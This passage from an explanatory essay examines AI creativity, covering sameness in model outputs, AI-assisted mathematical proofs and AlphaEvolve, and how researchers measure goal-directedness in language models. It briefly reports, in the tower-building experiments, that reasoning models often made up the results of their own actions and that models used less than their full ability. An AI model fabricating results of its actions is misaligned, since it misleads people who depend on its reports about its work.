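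The criticism is right, but it only reduces the effect and doesn't eliminate it. Pairs of answers in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of their metaphors about time. Nobody had measured how often people would write about a river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure this in a small pilot, but they suspected that most of their human volunteers had used a language model.

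In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids the argument about similarity scores by asking models for single words. When 105 models had to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". When they could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories, based on earlier studies in which people listed members of a category. Naming a tree takes little creativity, but the comparison with people suggests that the questions alone don't explain the sameness.

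Some of models' tendency to give the same common answers comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the open models whose training Parikh could follow stage by stage, answers moved most towards the common ones when developers trained the model on examples of good replies. Prompts can undo part of this. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase.

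Sameness is a serious problem for the novelty half of the definition, because a metaphor that four-fifths of answers share isn't new, however well a model words it. But running one model 50 times is less like asking 50 people than like asking one person the same question 50 times and wiping their memory after each answer. That person might well say "river" every time, and we wouldn't conclude that they had no imagination. However, hundreds of millions of people now go to the same few models for ideas, so habits that would be harmless in one author can narrow what a whole society writes. Sameness is therefore a good reason to worry about how people use AI, but it does little to show that no model ever has a new idea.

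### Does creating require intention or experience?

All these experiments assess the output, but some critics think creativity depends on how the output was produced. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not by "the chance fall of symbols". Turing suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet. If it could explain why "a summer's day" was better than "a spring day", people would have the same sort of evidence about it that a teacher has about a pupil.

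Jefferson had a point about chance. If a tin of paint falls off a shelf and leaves a beautiful pattern on the floor, the pattern is new and valuable, but nobody has been creative. So creativity takes more than novelty and value. If a painter then sees what is good about the pattern and builds a picture around it, that is creative, even though the painter never intended the spill. Creativity seems to require that someone or something guides the work, or at least recognizes what is worth keeping, but it doesn't require a plan for the finished product.

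Language models guide their writing to some extent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, planned a rhyme in advance and wrote the line to fit it, so the result was not an accident like the falling paint. Whether such a plan counts as an intention depends on the theories of mind discussed in connection with meaning.

The evidence that models recognize good work is weaker, since Mollick and Epoch AI both found that models often misjudge their own output. In practice, a person often selects from what the model produces. Someone who asks a chatbot for thirty titles and uses one deserves much of the credit for that title.

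Researchers could test whether a model can recognize its best writing. The model could write fifty openings for a story and choose the best, and readers could compare its choice with one picked at random, without knowing which was which. If readers preferred the model's choice no more often than the random one, the model would be generating without selecting, and the critics would be right that something important was missing. Human writers should take the same test, since many of them are poor judges of their own drafts.

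A critic may also say that good writing requires experience, so that only someone who has grieved can write well about grief. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results count against the general claim, because trained readers preferred the work of a system that had never lived through anything. But the model was fine-tuned on the work of authors who had, so its writing may reflect their experience as well as their style. A better experiment would compare passages about bereavement written by people who had been bereaved, people who had only read about it, and models. If readers could reliably identify the first group's passages and preferred them, experience would be giving those writers something that reading didn't.

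Other critics treat experience as part of what "creative" means, so a poem written without lived experience isn't creative, however good it is. No blind comparison can refute that. But by that definition AlphaGo's move 37 wasn't creative either, and its defenders would have to explain why the same move would be creative if a human had found it, since the move expresses nothing about anyone's life. They have a stronger case with a love poem or a letter of condolence, because readers often care that the writer means it. But a condolence letter can be sincere and completely unoriginal, which suggests that sincerity and creativity are different qualities.

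## Creativity in mathematics and science

Mathematics allows a better test than creative writing does of the objection that AI only recombines other people's work. A model's metaphor may closely copy one in its training data, and nobody can search every book and web page to find out. But if nobody had proved a theorem before, the model had no proof of it to copy. Anyone with enough skill can also check whether the proof is valid, whatever they think of its origin.

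People can still be mistaken about what is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems set by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually done a useful literature search, finding published solutions that the mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős's problems didn't know about.

A result from May 2026 is harder to dismiss. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, for points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so a model that only repeated what they had written would have reached the wrong answer.

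A critic can object that a new AI proof just puts old steps in a new order, but so does nearly every human proof, and Boden counted combining familiar ideas as one kind of creativity. The more interesting question is how far AI has gone beyond combining ideas.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a harness for problems where a computer can score an answer. One of these is the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal balls can touch a ball in the middle without overlapping. On a flat table, six coins fit around a seventh. Mathematicians can define the same problem in 11 dimensions, where nobody knows the answer. The search runs as follows:

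1. People write a simple program that produces an arrangement of balls, and mark the parts that the model may change. They also write an evaluator, a second program that checks for overlaps and counts the balls.
2. The harness gives a language model some earlier programs with their scores, and the model proposes a change.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
4. The harness saves the promising programs, including some unusual ones so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single approach. It then goes back to step 2.

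Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first program fits 500 balls. Of the next hundred changes, 90 crash or make balls overlap, eight don't help, and two raise the count to 510 and 512. Later prompts include those two programs, and the model may combine the tricks behind them. After many rounds, AlphaEvolve actually fitted 593 balls, one more than the previous record. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method since 1969 had needed 49. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer on about three-quarters and beat it on about a fifth.

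AlphaEvolve relies mostly on its evaluator to pick out which of the model's proposals are worth keeping. These proposals are often clever, but people decided what counts as better when they wrote the evaluator. This limits where the method works, since nobody can write a program that scores a half-finished proof or a promising theory.

A reasoning model that gets a single prompt has no such help. It tries approaches in its private reasoning text, drops those that fail and decides when it has finished, so it has to judge for itself whether an idea is promising. This method works for proofs as well as for arrangements of balls, but the answer may be wrong, so somebody has to check it afterwards.

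### 372 problems out of 4,000

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results that an unreleased model had produced, mostly by the single-prompt method. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the success rate is about 9.3% (372/4,000). This counts partial progress, so the rate for full solutions is lower. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, but even if each was the only one on its problem, the rate would fall only to about 9.2% (369/4,000).

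More errors may turn up. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release's computer science papers, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". It is also hard to say whether 9.3% is a good rate, because that depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were, and no mathematician has tried that many. But the objection that AI only ever recombines existing ideas fails if even one of the results is really new.

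People chose the problems and decided what to publish, but they did little else for most of the results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. People did more of the writing for an earlier batch of ten results in August, preparing the manuscripts with the model's help.

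The most important result in the October release was about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes there are below a number x, and they want to know how large its error can be. The error depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error is at most roughly x to the power θ. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. Until October, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, a version of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis".

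There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. The 7/8 result limits the error in the estimate to around 10³⁵, and the full hypothesis limits it to around 10²⁰, ignoring factors that grow more slowly.

Mathematicians had expected that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts, but the AI's proof didn't. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of the techniques came from Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, another number theorist. A third mathematician quoted in the article considered the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics up to then. Specialists who knew all the ingredients had missed it, so recombining known ideas can produce more than people tend to assume when they say that AI "only" recombines.

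### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and that it proves the statement of the hypothesis experts had already written in Lean, rather than an easier one. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

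The human contribution was much larger this time. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. He says that he came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas and found the right setting for them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The proof derives from an argument that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used around 1969 on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. But a zero can count more than once, as x = 3 counts twice for (x − 3)². If every solution is a tenfold zero, each counts as ten of the 100 zeros, so there are at most ten solutions.

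Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge and Claude imitated them with a chain of "theta lifts", which carry information from one family of highly symmetrical functions to another. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand links when X is a million. Alpöge predicted that this line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

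The proof combines an old strategy, some simple new ideas in a toy version of the problem, and at least one bold suggestion from the model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument also draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that a brilliant mathematician drove the process and that current AI could not have done it alone. He may well be right, but many human proofs have two authors, neither of whom could have found the proof alone, and we don't conclude that one of them wasn't creative. Whether Claude was creative depends on whether it supplied ideas or only carried out Alpöge's. The main evidence that it supplied ideas is Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company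 that makes Claude. The Lean code proves the theorem but doesn't show who thought of what.

DeepMind's result of 2 December, a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, also had a human guide. The conjecture is about number systems where a number can factor in more than one way. If we allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further. The class group measures how badly unique factorization fails. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group occurs. For one large family of number systems, they expected the group's size to be divisible by 3 about 44% of the time. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents that did the work,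 and that a computer checked the main theorems. Number theorists have had only a few days to work out how much of the argument is new.

### Who is the author?

OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, describes the dispute and reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI.

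Authorship involves responsibility as well as credit. When three of the October manuscripts turned out to be wrong, OpenAI withdrew them, and the model had no part in the withdrawal. One can therefore believe that only people should sign papers and still accept that the model had the idea. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) sensibly states in its acknowledgement that the author provided the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol produced the first proof, and the author then improved it. If more papers did this, it would be much easier to judge where the ideas come from.

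### Research ideas, before and after someone tries them

In most sciences nobody can check an idea by reading it, and how good it looks on paper can be misleading. Chenglei Si and colleagues showed this in two experiments on research about language models.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared proposals written by 49 researchers with proposals from a harness built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventy-nine experts reviewed them without knowing where each came from. On a ten-point scale for novelty, they gave the AI proposals an average of 5.6 and the human ones 4.8. But the model often repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were distinct.

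In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal and wrote a short paper on it, which reviewers then scored. Scores fell further for AI ideas than for human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and human ideas ended up ahead on many measures. The reviewers in the first study judged ideas that nobody had yet carried out, and they probably mistook some unworkable ideas for original ones.

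These were 2024 models, and they were not shown the results of their ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and colleagues provided those results through a loop much like AlphaEvolve's, in which a program carried out each idea and the model saw the outcome before proposing more. Within ten rounds, the model had cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But it tended to run out of ideas early. When the researchers used the results to train the model that proposed the ideas, its average idea improved but its best ones did not, because it settled on a few simple changes.

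Later models have become good at choosing experiments and designing studies, but they are not as good at choosing questions. Their advantage has therefore shifted since 2024 from proposing ideas that sounded new to finding approaches that work on a problem someone else has set.

### Exploring with other people's methods

That pattern supports a more careful version of the recombination objection, which is that AI explores existing theory very well but doesn't change it. The search for high-rank elliptic curves is a good example.

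An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that just touches the curve at this point meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many. The rank, which is 1 for this curve, is the number of starting solutions needed to generate all the rest, apart from a few special ones. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

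Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. He looked for whole families of curves with a fairly high rank, then searched them for members with an even higher rank. The record did not reach 29 until 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised it to 32 between August and November 2026. However, those searches used the technique that Elkies had pioneered.

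Going from 29 to 32 in a few months is impressive, and the curves are new and valuable. In Boden's terms this is exploratory creativity, and people also get credit when they find a new curve with an old method. But Elkies found a better search method in 2006, and the AI-assisted searches of 2026 did not produce one.

Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, said something similar about the August results. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he said that OpenAI's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". The objection fairly describes most of the record so far. But if creativity required starting a new branch of mathematics, nearly every working mathematician would fail to qualify too.

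### Has AI given mathematicians a new concept?

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the real goal is understanding and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. Hard problems are valuable largely because people have to invent new ideas to solve them, which then help with other problems. AI companies that use famous problems as benchmarks may get the solutions without the ideas.

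The Riemann proof illustrates the worry. Written out, it runs to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody can yet explain it to a colleague. Torres notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the October release called it "The beginning, not the completion".

This is a good argument about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't bear directly on whether the model was creative. A poem can be creative even if nobody understands it for fifty years. The lack of understanding would count against the model if the proof contained no ideas, as when a computer checks a billion cases. Dunn's description of the quasi-Riemann proof suggests that it does contain ideas, because he and other number theorists analyzed it and found connections they hadn't known about.

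Other researchers have already used AI results in their own work, some relying only on the result and others building on the method behind it. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes the 7/8 result, and its proof would work equally well if a person had found that result. The full Riemann hypothesis has since made the bound obsolete, because it implies that the constant is exactly 0. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the exact formulas of OpenAI's proof and gets a better number by adjusting how it combines them.

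The best candidate for an AI idea that led to further mathematics comes from the history of the Riemann proof. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, begins with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the full proof on 16 November. So an argument from one company's model seems to have helped a mathematician at another company work towards the proof. As its name suggests, the determinant was a new use of Stepanov's method, which makes it more than a fact for others to cite but less than a new concept.

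Chess provides a clearer, smaller-scale example. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere extracted from AlphaZero patterns of play that didn't appear in human games, and showed examples to four top grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. People can therefore learn something from a machine that no person had taught it, although researchers first had to extract it from the network.

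No AI system has yet produced a mathematical concept comparable to the group, which Évariste Galois used to explain why some equations have no formula for their solutions. People who deny that AI can transform a subject can fairly cite this. But the importance of a new concept can take decades to be recognized. Galois died in 1832, and groups became a standard part of mathematics only around 1870. The October manuscripts are two months old, and few people have read more than a handful of them.

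## Goals: measuring whether a system pursues one

A model that tries one route to a proof, drops it and tries another looks as if it wants to prove something. People who deny that AI systems have goals think this appearance is misleading. A language model learned to predict tokens from text written by people who were trying to get things done, so its output resembles theirs. Suppose someone gives a base model the first ten moves of a chess game between two beginners. It should continue with the kind of moves beginners make, including blunders, because those are the likeliest. A player who wanted to win would do something else. As a lack argument, this runs:

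1. Having a goal requires choosing actions for what they will bring about.
2. A text predictor chooses tokens only for how likely they are to come next.
3. So a text predictor has no goals.

Some early evidence fitted the conclusion. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Hong, Levine and Dragan found that language models did not aim at any outcome of their own in conversation.

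Premise 2 describes a base model fairly well. It is less accurate after reinforcement learning, because the model then gives high probability to tokens that have led to high scores. AlphaGo's policy network also output only probabilities, but after DeepMind improved it through self-play, the moves it rated as likely tended to win. A critic can reply that the choosing happened in training and that the network now only repeats what worked. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what it takes to have a goal.

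### Two accounts of having a goal

Daniel Dennett's answer was the "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A good chess player can predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win, though nobody can do so by studying its circuits. On this interpretationist view, a system has a goal if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes interpretationism as, roughly, the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent.

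On the other account, a goal is a state inside the system that guides what it does. My desire for coffee helps cause me to walk to the kitchen, whether or not anyone is trying to predict my behavior.

The two accounts differ on whether Ned Block's imaginary look-up table has a goal. A table that listed a strong reply to every chess position would be easy to predict by assuming that it wanted to win, so it seems to have that goal by Dennett's test. But nothing in the table represents winning or guides it toward winning, so on the second account it has no goal. Evidence from behaviour therefore bears mostly on the first account, and applying the second also requires evidence about the system's internal workings.

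### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They model a creature that pursues the goal with some degree of skill, adjust the skill until the model predicts the real behaviour as well as it can, and compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single choice among k options,

goal-directedness = average of log p(choice) − log(1/k)

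Here p(choice) is the probability that the best-fitting model gave to what the creature did. Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the best-fitting model gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the model's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

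A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and a mouse is unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by accident. For the same reason, easy goals produce lower scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a small simulated world from one square to four, a perfect agent's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving would have got there anyway.

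The result depends heavily on which goal the researcher tests for. If the goal can be "to produce exactly this output", any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model against its own text would tell us little. The goal has to be some effect beyond the output, such as getting a program to run. A low score is also ambiguous, because a mouse that wanted the cheese would still do badly if its nose were blocked.

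### Towers of blocks

Everitt and colleagues tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (possible − random)

"Actual" is how well the system does, "random" is how well it would do by acting at random, and "possible" is how well it could do by making full use of its own abilities. A score of 1 means the system used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

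For example, a model might have to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, with invented heights of 10, 8 and 6 centimetres. The three possible towers are 18, 16 and 14 centimetres tall, so choosing at random gives an average of 16. The model can't see the heights, but it can measure a block any number of times, with some error in each measurement.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
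|---|---|---|
| Random tower | 16 cm | 16 cm |
| Possible with its own abilities | 18 cm | 16.5 cm |
| Actual average | 17 cm | 16.5 cm |
| Goal-directedness | (17 − 16)/(18 − 16) = 0.5 | (16.5 − 16)/(16.5 − 16) = 1 |

The strong model measures accurately when measuring is its only job, but when building a tower it takes one quick reading of each block and sometimes picks the wrong pair. The weak model measures badly even at its best, so it builds lower towers, but it is fully goal-directed because it could not have built better ones.

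In the experiments, the typical error in a reading was a tenth of the block's height. One reading of each block would make a 9-centimetre block seem taller than a 10-centimetre one about 23% of the time, and averaging nine readings of each would reduce that to about 1%. To measure a model's ability, the researchers had it estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors as large as the model's and always chose the pair that looked tallest.

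They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in spring 2025 on four tasks, each with three to five blocks. One task was building the tall tower. In another, the models knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, the models also had to build those two towers, while the program sometimes replaced a move with a random one or interrupted with a passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined the other three.

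Most of the models used less than their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all of it, and seemed to fall slightly short only on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, and then continued without doing so.

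The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and in a similar order in a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse. Telling it to "really go for it" improved them a little, but didn't bring it close to its full ability.

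Using less than one's full ability is poor evidence of having no goal, since people with goals often do it. Developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would discourage measuring a block nine times. The experiment also assumes that a model understands how the smaller jobs fit together, and the researchers had to hint to the models that their first arrangement might not be the best. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions. The models tested were from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how fully current models use their abilities.

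A perfect score wouldn't prove much by itself either. A thermostat would score 1 for keeping a room warm, because it makes full use of the little it can do. To test whether a system has goals under the second account, researchers have to examine its internal workings.

### An agent in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of evidence. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and had it move one square at a time towards a marked goal. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide, and the model chose the best move less often in those that were larger or had more walls.

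The researchers then rotated or reflected the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave a maze just as hard, but would lower the performance of an agent that only had a habit of moving right and down, or that had learned what certain mazes look like. Performance showed no statistically significant change. This is better evidence of a goal than success in one set of mazes, because a real goal should predict behaviour even when the surroundings change, unlike a habit that happens to lead to the goal.

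In a second test, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. In every run, it collected the key, unlocked the door and reached the goal. Collecting the key was useful only for reaching the goal.

When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It could see the whole maze, so it had no reason to expect a door. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. This looks like a habit competing with the goal. It distracts the agent, though the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs.

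To find out what the model represented internally, the researchers trained probes on its activity from before it began to reason about a move. They found something like a rough map of the maze. The best probe identified what was in each square about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even in the largest mazes, but it recovered the walls poorly.

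Arghal and colleagues used this blurry decoded map to examine the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the map had been accurate. They conclude that many failures came from mistaken beliefs about the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but the 58% figure supports it less than it seems to. One or two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so a map with the goal in a random place would make perhaps a quarter to a half of the wrong moves look right. The true maze also generally predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did.

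Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move much better (66.5%) but longer sequences less well than before, and the map was harder to read. The model seems to start with a rough plan and then concentrate on its next step.

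The second account most needs evidence that these states guide the agent's moves, and that evidence is weak. The researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing single layers at the places where the probes had recovered the map had no effect. In the Othello experiment, by contrast, altering the internal board changed the model's predictions to match. The maze agent carried information about its position, its goal and its next few moves, but nobody has shown that it used the map the probes recovered to choose those moves.

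### How long a task an agent can finish

People also judge how committed someone is to a goal by whether they keep at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known measure of the length of task that agents can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve to their success rates. In a simple form, the curve is

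chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where t is the time the task takes a person and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, and METR calls h the 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and s is 1 (both invented), the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 16-hour ones.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR has in mind tasks more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

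*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had too few long tasks that the model failed. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with a set that includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

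Long tasks are relevant to goals because small errors accumulate. If a task has 1,000 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent needs to get each step right 99.93% of the time to succeed half the time. An agent that notices its mistakes and returns to the task can succeed as often with much lower accuracy per step. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. If so, much of the later improvement may have come from agents getting better at staying on task, which is close to what people mean by pursuing a goal.

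However, the horizon can't separate greater persistence from ordinary gains in skill. An agent that knows more about programming makes fewer mistakes to recover from, so its horizon grows even if it is no more persistent. Nobody has yet estimated what an agent could achieve on week-long tasks with full use of its abilities, as Everitt and colleagues did for towers.

The numbers are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make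 the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

A larger doubt is whether agents keep going as well outside a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also did badly on the new METR tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

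In most of METR's tasks, a program can check whether the agent has succeeded, so the goal is clear from the start. In much ordinary work, people have to decide what would count as a good result before they can aim at it. The evidence that agents keep pursuing a goal is therefore strong when the goal is well defined and much weaker when it is vague.

### What does the mouse want?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model might fit equally well. They argue this using variations on an example of a mouse and its cheese.

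In the first case, the mouse is looking for cheese where there is none. No route is better than another, so searching looks the same as wandering. In the second, a stone wants cheese but can't move, and in the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Behaviour gives no evidence about the goal in any of these cases. Everitt and colleagues' score is undefined, because actual, random and possible performance are all the same and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0.

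That seems to be the right result, because these situations contain no evidence. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nothing ever hits it, and someone can test this by hitting a similar glass. Likewise, a researcher can put cheese back in the grid and see where the mouse goes. If having a goal depends on what a system would do across many situations, the system can still have one when a single situation is uninformative. The stone fails every such test, so there is no reason to say that it craves anything.

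The objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be content to have it tomorrow. Experiments can rule out some of these possibilities. If the mouse ignores the cheese after a large meal of seeds, it probably wanted food, and if it runs as fast towards cream cheese as towards cheddar, it didn't want cheddar in particular. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no list of experiments could settle every such distinction, because there is always a finer one that nobody has tested.

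This leaves the goal partly undetermined, but it doesn't leave it up to the observer. A mountain's height depends on whether people measure from sea level or the valley floor, but those who agree on the starting point get the same answer. Similarly, two researchers who agree to test whether a mouse is seeking cheese rather than seeds should get the same result from the same mouse. Human goals are no more precise. A runner may be unable to say whether she wants to finish the race or beat her sister, and she still has a goal.

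Goals are harder to measure when there is a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it can't tell whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A researcher can test each mouse alone but would miss goals that arise only when the mice are together, and the calculations soon become impossible as the number of choices grows. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore recommend watching groups of agents in realistic simulations. This is sensible for teams of AI agents, which the tower and maze experiments don't cover.

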